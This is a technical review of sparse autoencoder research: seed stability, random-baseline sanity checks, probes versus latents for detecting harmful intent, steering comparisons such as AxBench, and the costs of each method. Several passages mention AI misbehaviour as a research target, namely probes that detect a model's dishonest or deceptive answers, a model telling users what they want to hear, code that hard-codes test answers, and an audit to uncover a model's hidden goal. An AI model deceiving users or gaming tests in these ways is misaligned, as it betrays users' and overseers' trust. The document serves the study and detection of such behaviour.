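Both dictionaries reconstruct all three activations exactly, with two active latents each time. The latent values add up to 9 for both, so even an L1 penalty doesn't favor either one. With A, the second latent has the same value throughout, so someone might conclude that it represents something constant, whereas with B both latents rise together.

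An L1 penalty rules out many other dictionaries that a TopK SAE with k = 2 would allow. This may be one reason L1 SAEs are more stable.

More varied data can also break the tie between A and B. Representing the activation (1, 0) takes one latent with A but two with B. Features must therefore sometimes appear without the features they usually occur with, and Nelson and colleagues include a version of this requirement in their conditions for a nearly unique solution. Cui and colleagues' theory also guarantees a unique solution if features are extremely sparse.

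Song and colleagues use an older theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the dictionary meets the spark condition, reconstruction is perfect and the data contain a suitable set of examples. The size of this set is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. With 16 latents and k = 3, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the number has more than 300 digits.

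The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, not a minimum. In the small case, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features with 50,000 examples. The theorem can't guarantee that a real SAE has a unique solution.

### Unstable latents in stable groups

If several dictionaries fit equally well, an unstable latent may be one of many ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs found the 80 features almost every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although runs with different seeds found similar planes.

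In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents filled a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable ones, and the part found with one seed also described the unstable latents from other seeds well. This suggests that here too the SAEs were dividing up the same region in different ways. If so, researchers should study the unstable latents as a group rather than give each one its own meaning.

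The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from artificial data. By the paper's measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That region is so large that knowing a latent lies in it reveals little about what the latent represents. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

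### SAEs with random parts

Comparing seeds shows whether training gives consistent results, but not whether those results are better than chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests the latter in two ways.

The first test used artificial activations with 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%.

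Recovering so many features from 100 dimensions is difficult, but not always impossible. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 out of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. Variance explained can therefore be a misleading measure of feature recovery, even when an SAE has the correct L0.

The second test uses real language models, where nobody knows the true features. It compares fully trained SAEs with three baselines whose training is restricted:

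- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, while the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.

The paper reports that these baselines match trained SAEs on reconstruction, automatic labelling, k-sparse probing and causal editing. The editing test swaps latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using the better of two random starting schemes for each baseline:

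| | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparison takes the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The detailed comparison covered 30 cases across layers and models, with only three seeds per SAE. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 cases, and were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 and at editing in 20.

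The baselines are also only partly random. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so training can still affect when its latents fire, even though their directions are random. In the soft-frozen SAE, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot about the model, so its label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, doesn't show that random latents are as interpretable as trained ones. With the frozen encoder, which fixes what each latent responds to, only about 30% of latents had a label score above 0.7.

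Still, the close scores are a serious problem for the measures. With 73,728 latents to choose from, chance matches are likely, which helps explain why even a frozen encoder does fairly well at probing.

Another weakness of the editing score is that it averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing could therefore score about 0.5, so a tie between a trained SAE and a baseline means little unless both score well above that. In a later layer of Gemma, trained SAEs and baselines all scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.49 at editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE.

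*Sanity Checks* describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs in general. If a trained SAE only matches a baseline, its score is not good evidence that it learned meaningful latents. The latents may still be meaningful, but showing this requires a test on which the baseline does worse.

### SAEs for untrained language models

Another control removes what the language model has learned and trains the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in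 the vectors that represent tokens at its input and output.

They then scored automatic labels for 100 latents per SAE. They used a version of the label test in which a language model judges whether the latent fired on marked tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it still receives meaningful text. The word "snake" enters the network as the same vector every time, and random layers can transform this vector without erasing it. A latent can therefore detect "snake" in a model that has learned nothing, and the label "the word snake" will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the label scores fell almost to chance.

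The latents in trained and random models did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, most latents kept responding to one or a few tokens.

A good label score shows that the label predicts when a latent fires, but not that the model learned the concept. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their comparison with random models also can't show that a particular latent in a trained model is trivial, because two SAEs can have the same average score and very different latents.

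Retraining SAEs with different seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, a much smaller share of latents was stable, although many still had high label scores. The stability of SAEs for the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on something that GPT-2 learned, not just on the SAE design or the text.

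## Detecting a known concept with latents or with supervised probes

Another way to judge SAEs is to compare them with a simpler method on a practical task, such as detecting a concept. A researcher picks the concept, labels some examples and checks which method recognises it best in new text.

A dense probe should detect a concept better than latents on text like its training data, because it is trained directly on the labels. SAE researchers hoped that latents would do better on text unlike the training data. A dense probe can rely on anything that separates its training examples, including incidental differences in formatting, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have fewer incidental differences to rely on. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in the March 2025 study that set off the argument on X.

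### Harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request kept its label even if the model went along with it. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Their out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other collections. Some were harmful requests disguised in ways that the training set didn't contain, and others looked harmful but were not.

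At layer 20, a dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The best single latents did worse, though a few came close. Smith and colleagues then tried k-sparse probes with 2 to 50 latents. Those with five or more were nearly perfect on in-distribution prompts but lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

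Unsuitable training text explained part of the gap. The original SAEs for the chat model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts rather than real conversations with the model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations improved the best single latents a lot, but they still fell short of the dense probe, as did the best latents from SAEs trained on conversations from scratch. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference, so a shortage of relevant examples was probably not the main problem.

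An SAE had little room to improve on the dense probe, which was already almost perfect. The dense probe also benefited from the SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts and had removed them before training any probe. Without that step, the dense probe might have learned the formatting and done worse on the OOD set.

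### What the reconstruction leaves out

The latents lacked some of the information that the dense probe used. To measure this loss, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes did only about 0.002 worse on familiar test prompts, but on the OOD set they did 0.048 worse with the original SAE and 0.039 worse with a fine-tuned one.

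For any single linear probe, this loss is easy to calculate. An activation x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and its error e, so a probe with weights w has the score

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

plus a constant. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers applied this split to a probe that distinguishes correct code from code that merely hard-codes the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's margin came from the reconstruction, and 74% came from the error. Ablating the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's score changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the original activations. This was one probe on one model, but it shows how a list of relevant latents can seem to explain a probe while missing most of what the probe uses.

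### Results on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be an unusually bad concept for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with other methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether a named athlete plays basketball.

Most of the experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The researchers built each SAE probe by picking the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and training a linear classifier on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, ranging from linear classifiers to small neural networks.

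A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then recorded its test score. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

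They then tried harder conditions, in which they expected interpretable latents to be more useful:

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain over a linear classifier |
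| Shifted data | Eight tests with translated, altered or harder text | SAE probes often did worse than a linear classifier |

When labels were noisy or the data had shifted, validation scores would have been misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with a linear classifier on the activations.

In one of the shifted tests, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and none of 15 other languages activated it as strongly as English did. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that it depended on the language.

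The other possible cause was spurious latents, which happened to match the training labels. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the latents in three probes by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised the OOD score on two of the tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the data changed. So the main problem was that even relevant latents covered too little of the concept. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn, from their work on images, that latents that detect an unfamiliar concept accurately may still cover only part of it.

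Newer designs have not done much better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE types released over about 14 months and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used the same 113 tasks to test a dictionary designed to vary less between random seeds. Probes using one or five of its latents scored about the same as those using latents from the best SAEs.

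### Combining evidence across a prompt

Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They described the work as preliminary.

Classifiers trained on latents did best with max-pooling, which records each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. A classifier that reads only the last token can miss evidence from earlier in the text, and max-pooling provided about 100 times as many active latents as the last token alone. Max-pooled latents did as well as the activations or slightly better on prompts written by a language model, but in Claude 3 Sonnet the activations did slightly better on prompts written by people.

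Latents had their largest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as Base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the activations. The SAE had trained on text that was 90% biology, and the classifier could combine many latents, so if one failed on Korean text, others could make up for it. These differences may explain why the result seems to contradict the living-room result.

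Kantamneni and colleagues thought that the comparison was unfair to the activations. Max-pooling suits latents because each latent is supposed to mean something by itself. Single coordinates of an activation usually mean little, so their maximum values mean little too. A better alternative is an attention probe, which learns one set of weights to decide how much each token matters and another to score the tokens. Its output is

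a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …

where xₜ is the activation at token t, v holds the scoring weights, and the a's are positive and add up to 1. If the concept appears in only one sentence of a long prompt, the probe can give nearly all its weight to that sentence.

On 60 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat the standard last-token methods 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. When both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so adding attention probes as the pooled baseline removed more than half of the apparent wins. The researchers didn't have Anthropic's data, so they couldn't check whether an attention probe would also have closed the gap on translated and encoded prompts.

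### Comparisons from 2026

Results from 2026 mostly agree with the earlier ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares latents and activations from Gemma 2 27B as inputs for lie detectors. Latents did not clearly improve detection overall, but they helped some probes when the lies involved pressure to cause harm, perhaps because the latents separated deception from other safety-related signals.

The same gap appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes an SAE for a model of particle-detector data. A linear probe predicted errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual latent passed the researchers' tests for that concept.

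*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports a result in favour of SAEs, but for a different problem, in which only safe examples are available and the detector must flag anything unlike them. For one anomaly detector, switching from activations to latents raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. An ordinary probe can't be used here because it needs examples of both classes. The 0.806 is far below the 0.999 that Smith and colleagues got with labels, although the tests were different.

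### Why labels help

A dense probe learns from the labels, while an SAE's loss takes no account of which concepts anyone cares about.

Suppose that a concept always adds 0.4 units along its own direction, at right angles to everything else in the activation. A probe can detect it perfectly by checking for a value above 0.2. An SAE with an L1 penalty of λ = 1 does better to ignore it. Leaving it out costs 0.4² = 0.16 in squared error. Giving it a latent with value z costs

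(0.4 − z)² + z = 0.16 + 0.2z + z²

which is more than 0.16 for every positive z. The concept could matter a great deal to the language model and to the researcher, and the SAE would still have no reason to represent it.

When an SAE does represent the concept, it may divide it up in an inconvenient way. A dense probe is unaffected by this. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the latents' decoder directions and z₁, z₂ and so on are their values, the probe's score is

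w·x = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

plus a constant. The probe therefore picks up the concept from every latent whose direction contains some of it, and from the reconstruction error as well. This is why the dense probe in the first-letter test recognised "short" as an S-word when the main S latent did not. A k-sparse probe would have needed to include the latent for "short", and then one for every other absorbed word.

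Latents don't save much labelling either. Somebody has to choose among thousands of latents, and a k-sparse probe does this using the same labelled examples that would train a dense probe. With few examples, many latents will fit by chance. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and each fires at random on a fifth of all prompts. Given three positive and three negative examples, the chance that a particular latent fires on all three positives and none of the negatives is 0.2³ × 0.8³, or about 0.4%, so about 67 latents would look like perfect detectors.

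A researcher could instead choose a latent by its automatic label, but the living-room latent failed in French despite having a good label. Discovering that failure required labelled test sentences.

### When latents can win

None of this proves that supervised probes must detect concepts better than latents. Latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain information that it lacks. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason why latents do worse at detection. But a linear probe may be unable to use all the information in the activation, and an SAE's encoder, which is nonlinear, might extract some of what the probe misses.

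Consider three concepts in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that at most one is present at a time. The first two can have a strength of 2, which gives activations of (2, 0) and (0, 2). The third has a strength of 1. If nothing is present, the activation is (0, 0). The third concept's activation is a weighted average of the others:

(0.6, 0.8) = 0.3 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 2) + 0.3 × (0, 0)

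A linear probe's score for an average of activations is the average of its scores for those activations. So if the three other activations score below the threshold, (0.6, 0.8) must too, and no linear probe can detect the third concept without false alarms. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and the correct dictionary can, because it picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition makes this a general problem. Even when activations are linear sums of concepts, a linear probe may not be able to recover each concept. They estimate that for a million concepts with 100 active at a time, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones need about 20,000. Many language models have about 4,000. The problem is worst when concepts appear in new combinations, because a probe that worked on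 the old combinations may fail.

In their experiments with artificial data, SAEs also failed on new combinations, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each activation didn't close the gap, but the same search was almost perfect when given the true directions. On real activations from Pythia-70M, a very small model, sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat probes on the activations. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. So a better dictionary might reverse the usual result, but nobody has shown this on a large model.

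Mislabelled data is another possible exception, because a probe can learn the errors. One of the 113 datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On test sentences where the vote and the label differed, a single latent matched the vote most often, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents and then a linear classifier on the activations. But all three were about equally accurate on the whole test set, and the linear classifier could also be used to find mislabelled sentences.

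### What each method costs

Training an SAE costs far more than training a probe. Google DeepMind reported that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 175,000 hours, which would cost $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. That excludes the cost of running the Gemma models to produce the activations and of storing about 20 pebibytes of them.

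This money paid for hundreds of SAEs, so a single one costs much less, and anyone can download them for free. But an SAE has to match the model and layer, so a company with a new model would need to train its own. Even a fairly small SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 latents, has about 117 million weights. A dense probe has 3,584 weights, one for each coordinate of the activation, and an ordinary computer can train it in seconds or minutes once the activations are available.

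After training, running one ReLU or JumpReLU latent takes about as much computation as running one dense probe, because both compute a weighted sum of the same coordinates. Training one SAE also provides latents for many concepts, though selecting and checking the latents for each concept still requires labels.

Collecting labelled data is usually the hardest part of building a probe, and it can be a serious obstacle for rare behaviour, such as a model deceiving its users. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding many negative examples, which are usually easy to collect, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50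 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but increasing them tenfold or more made the probes worse. They warn that spam is an easy concept for modern models, so detecting a new and subtle kind of deception might require many more examples.

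### DeepMind's change of priorities

After the harmful-intent study, Nanda's team gave SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that the method was unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and that the field had probably invested too much in it. They still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. They wanted future SAE research to focus on known faults instead of the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

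In December 2025 the team went further and announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of practical problems with measurable results. The team also thought it had been wrong to judge progress in its 2024 SAE work by reconstruction and sparsity, which had revealed little about what SAEs were good for.

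*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dataset once there is a clear thing to study. It mentions one counterexample, in which Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs were better for detecting personal information in text, but did worse when all the data was in English.

### Whether probing tests the SAE

Marks objected to the conclusions that Nanda's team drew from sparse probing. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into meaningful latents, a probe on a few of those latents might not generalise better than a dense probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, this is a limitation of interpretability in general, and we learn little about SAEs from it.

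For example, the model might not represent "harmful intent" as a single feature. If it instead has separate features for violence, secrecy, illegal goods and hundreds of other things, a perfect SAE would have a latent for each of these but none for harmful intent, and a probe that uses five latents would miss most of the evidence.

Nanda replied that the probing study was only one reason for his change of mind. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had many faults, such as absorption and missing features, and their few successes either seemed contrived or involved discovery. He also thought that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful in practice, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with results slightly worse than a dense probe's, but he took a clear gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts,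 either because harmful intent isn't a real unit in the model or because the SAE was poor.

As Marks correctly points out, a k-sparse probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the SAE's quality, but this doesn't explain the results of the dense probes that Smith and colleagues trained on reconstructions. Those probes could combine any number of latents and still lost 0.048 on the OOD set, so the SAE had discarded or distorted something useful. The living-room latent's inactivity in French is also a property of the SAE, though it would be a fault only if Gemma uses the same feature for the phrase in both languages.

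Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what its user wants to hear might give identical answers on all the available data, so nobody could use labels to tell them apart. He estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding unexpected problems. Another participant doubted that cases where the data can't be collected would be common, since the effort that goes into interpretability could go into creating better data.

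### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues, who defend SAEs as a tool for discovery, attribute the method's mixed record to whether a concept is the input or the output of a task. The concept is an input in detection and steering, where someone names it in advance and the method has to act on it, and an output in discovery. SAEs have done badly when the concept is an input, both in the 113-dataset comparison and on AxBench, a benchmark that also covers steering.

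One of their main examples of successful discovery is a method by Movva and colleagues for generating hypotheses from text. Given a set of news headlines and the number of readers who clicked on each, the method works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model label these latents.
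4. Treat each label as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or simply asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

Their other main example comes from Anthropic's study of how a language model writes rhymes. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Experiments that changed these latents supported this. The study used cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Without them, a researcher might not have known to look for "rabbit" at that point.

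Researchers can check such findings without relying on the latents. Someone studying which headlines get clicks could take a hypothesis from a latent for protests, then have people or a language model label whether each headline is about protests, and test the hypothesis on those labels. A researcher who also wants a detector can train a probe on the same labels.

The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is promising but more limited than the evidence on detection. Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two detailed examples, and Movva is also an author of their paper. Researchers can also make some of the same discoveries with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues first used a latent to notice that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop, but they could have found this by running a linear classifier over ordinary text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.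 Marks was impressed by SAEs in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal, until plain semantic search of the training data also worked.

Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between known and unknown concepts may be too sharp. Some recent methods use SAEs successfully on known concepts, especially when cost matters, and some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts.

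## Steering with latents, prompts and supervised directions

Steering is harder than detection because the direction a researcher adds must change what the model writes, while a detector only has to read information from the activations. Golden Gate Claude showed that a latent can steer a model, but one example doesn't establish how often latents work or whether simpler methods work better.

### The AxBench comparison

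*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of steering the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each model. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it. Gemma wrote another 72 responses without special instructions, and these served as negative examples. The detection test also had harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, for example, a harder negative might mention a bank that lends money.

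In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. A language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on the other five.

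These were the main methods:

- Prompting: a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.
- Fine-tuning: LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations.
- Difference-in-means: the steering direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.
- Linear probe: the steering direction is the probe's weights.
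- ReFT-r1: this method, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the positive responses more likely when added to the activations.
- SAE: the steering direction is a latent's decoder direction. One version used the latent whose label had supplied the concept, and the other used the latent with the best AUROC on the training examples.

The table shows average detection scores over all four layers and average steering scores for each model.

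| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, latent chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

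Prompting steered the larger model best by a wide margin, while the SAE latents scored less than 0.2 out of 2. When each method was compared with the SAE concept by concept, ReFT-r1 had a win rate of 82% and difference-in-means had 59%, counting ties as half a win.

The latents chosen by label were also poor detectors, especially when the concept was rare. At layer 10 of the smaller model, their F1 was 0.77 when half the examples were positive, but only 0.28 when about 1% were. ReFT-r1's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74.

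Bad labels caused much of the detection problem. Choosing the latent with labelled examples closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. This means the SAE usually had a latent that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one whose label named the concept. The concepts were fairly easy to detect, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels explain part of the SAEs' poor performance. Automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

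But the better detectors didn't steer any better. The linear probe, one of the best detectors in the comparison, steered worse than the latents.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

The best direction for detecting a concept may also change unrelated properties when used for steering. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, and an unrelated property adds some multiple of (1, 1). A probe can detect the concept perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, because the unrelated property then cancels out. The probe's direction is (1, −1), which equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so steering with it adds the concept but also removes some of the unrelated property. Difference-in-means would give (1, 0), as long as the unrelated property is equally strong on average in examples with and without the concept.

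An SAE can avoid this problem because it detects with the encoder and steers with the decoder. But a latent may still detect something that has little influence on what the model does next.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B about places and other things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". It often made up an answer. One Gemma Scope latent fired on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones. If this latent controlled whether Gemma said it didn't know, amplifying it should have made Gemma say so more often. They amplified it by up to 50 times, but Gemma said it didn't know no more often than before, and it gave two fewer correct answers about real things.

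The fault wasn't specific to SAEs. A difference-in-means direction separated real from invented names perfectly, yet adding it made Gemma invent more answers.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of steering into three factors. For a small push along a direction, the change in the probability of words that express the concept is approximately the product of:

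- capacity, or how much the push changes the model's output at all
- responsiveness, which is low if the concept's words are very unlikely in this context or already almost certain
- alignment, or how well the change in output favours the concept's words over others.

For example, suppose a push raises only the logit of "green", by a small amount a. If "green" has probability p, its probability rises by about a × p × (1 − p). This is 0.16a when p is 0.2 but about 0.001a when p is 0.001, so the effect is about 160 times smaller. If the push raises every logit equally, the probabilities don't change.

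Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. High-capacity directions numbered only about 1% of the dimensions and varied with the context.

Training probes on only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but raised the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. These experiments used probes and difference-in-means, not latents, but the same problem could affect SAEs because their usual loss doesn't account for capacity.

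### Choosing latents by their effect

Automatic labels describe what makes a latent fire, so they are a poor guide to what amplifying it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input latents, which respond to particular words, from output latents, which make particular words more likely. An input latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying an output latent for "hair" in layer 22 produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

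Most latents in the first half of the model were input latents. Output latents were most common in the last third, and few latents were both.

To find output latents, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. They then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the highest-ranked of these tokens becomes. Computing this output score requires one run of the model and no labelled examples of the concept.

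On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The layer 31 score is higher than ReFT-r1's 0.401, although ReFT-r1 used labelled data.

However, the comparison favors the SAEs because the filter drops concepts with weak latents instead of finding better latents for them, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500 concepts. The unfiltered scores were also well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported for the same layers. Arad and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have differed or the judge may be unstable. Either way, small differences between AxBench scores from separate papers mean little.

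*From Input to Output* (2026) compares filters on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B at every level of strictness, from keeping all 500 concepts to keeping very few. A filter based on both what activates a latent and what the latent changes did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. The output score therefore did slightly worse than no filter, so its success on the larger model may not carry over to this smaller one.

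### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on bad labels. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, including ones on cooking, law and sports. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the share of tokens in each post on which a latent fires, and count the latent as a detector if this share exceeds a threshold.
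2. Compare its detections with each tag, using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

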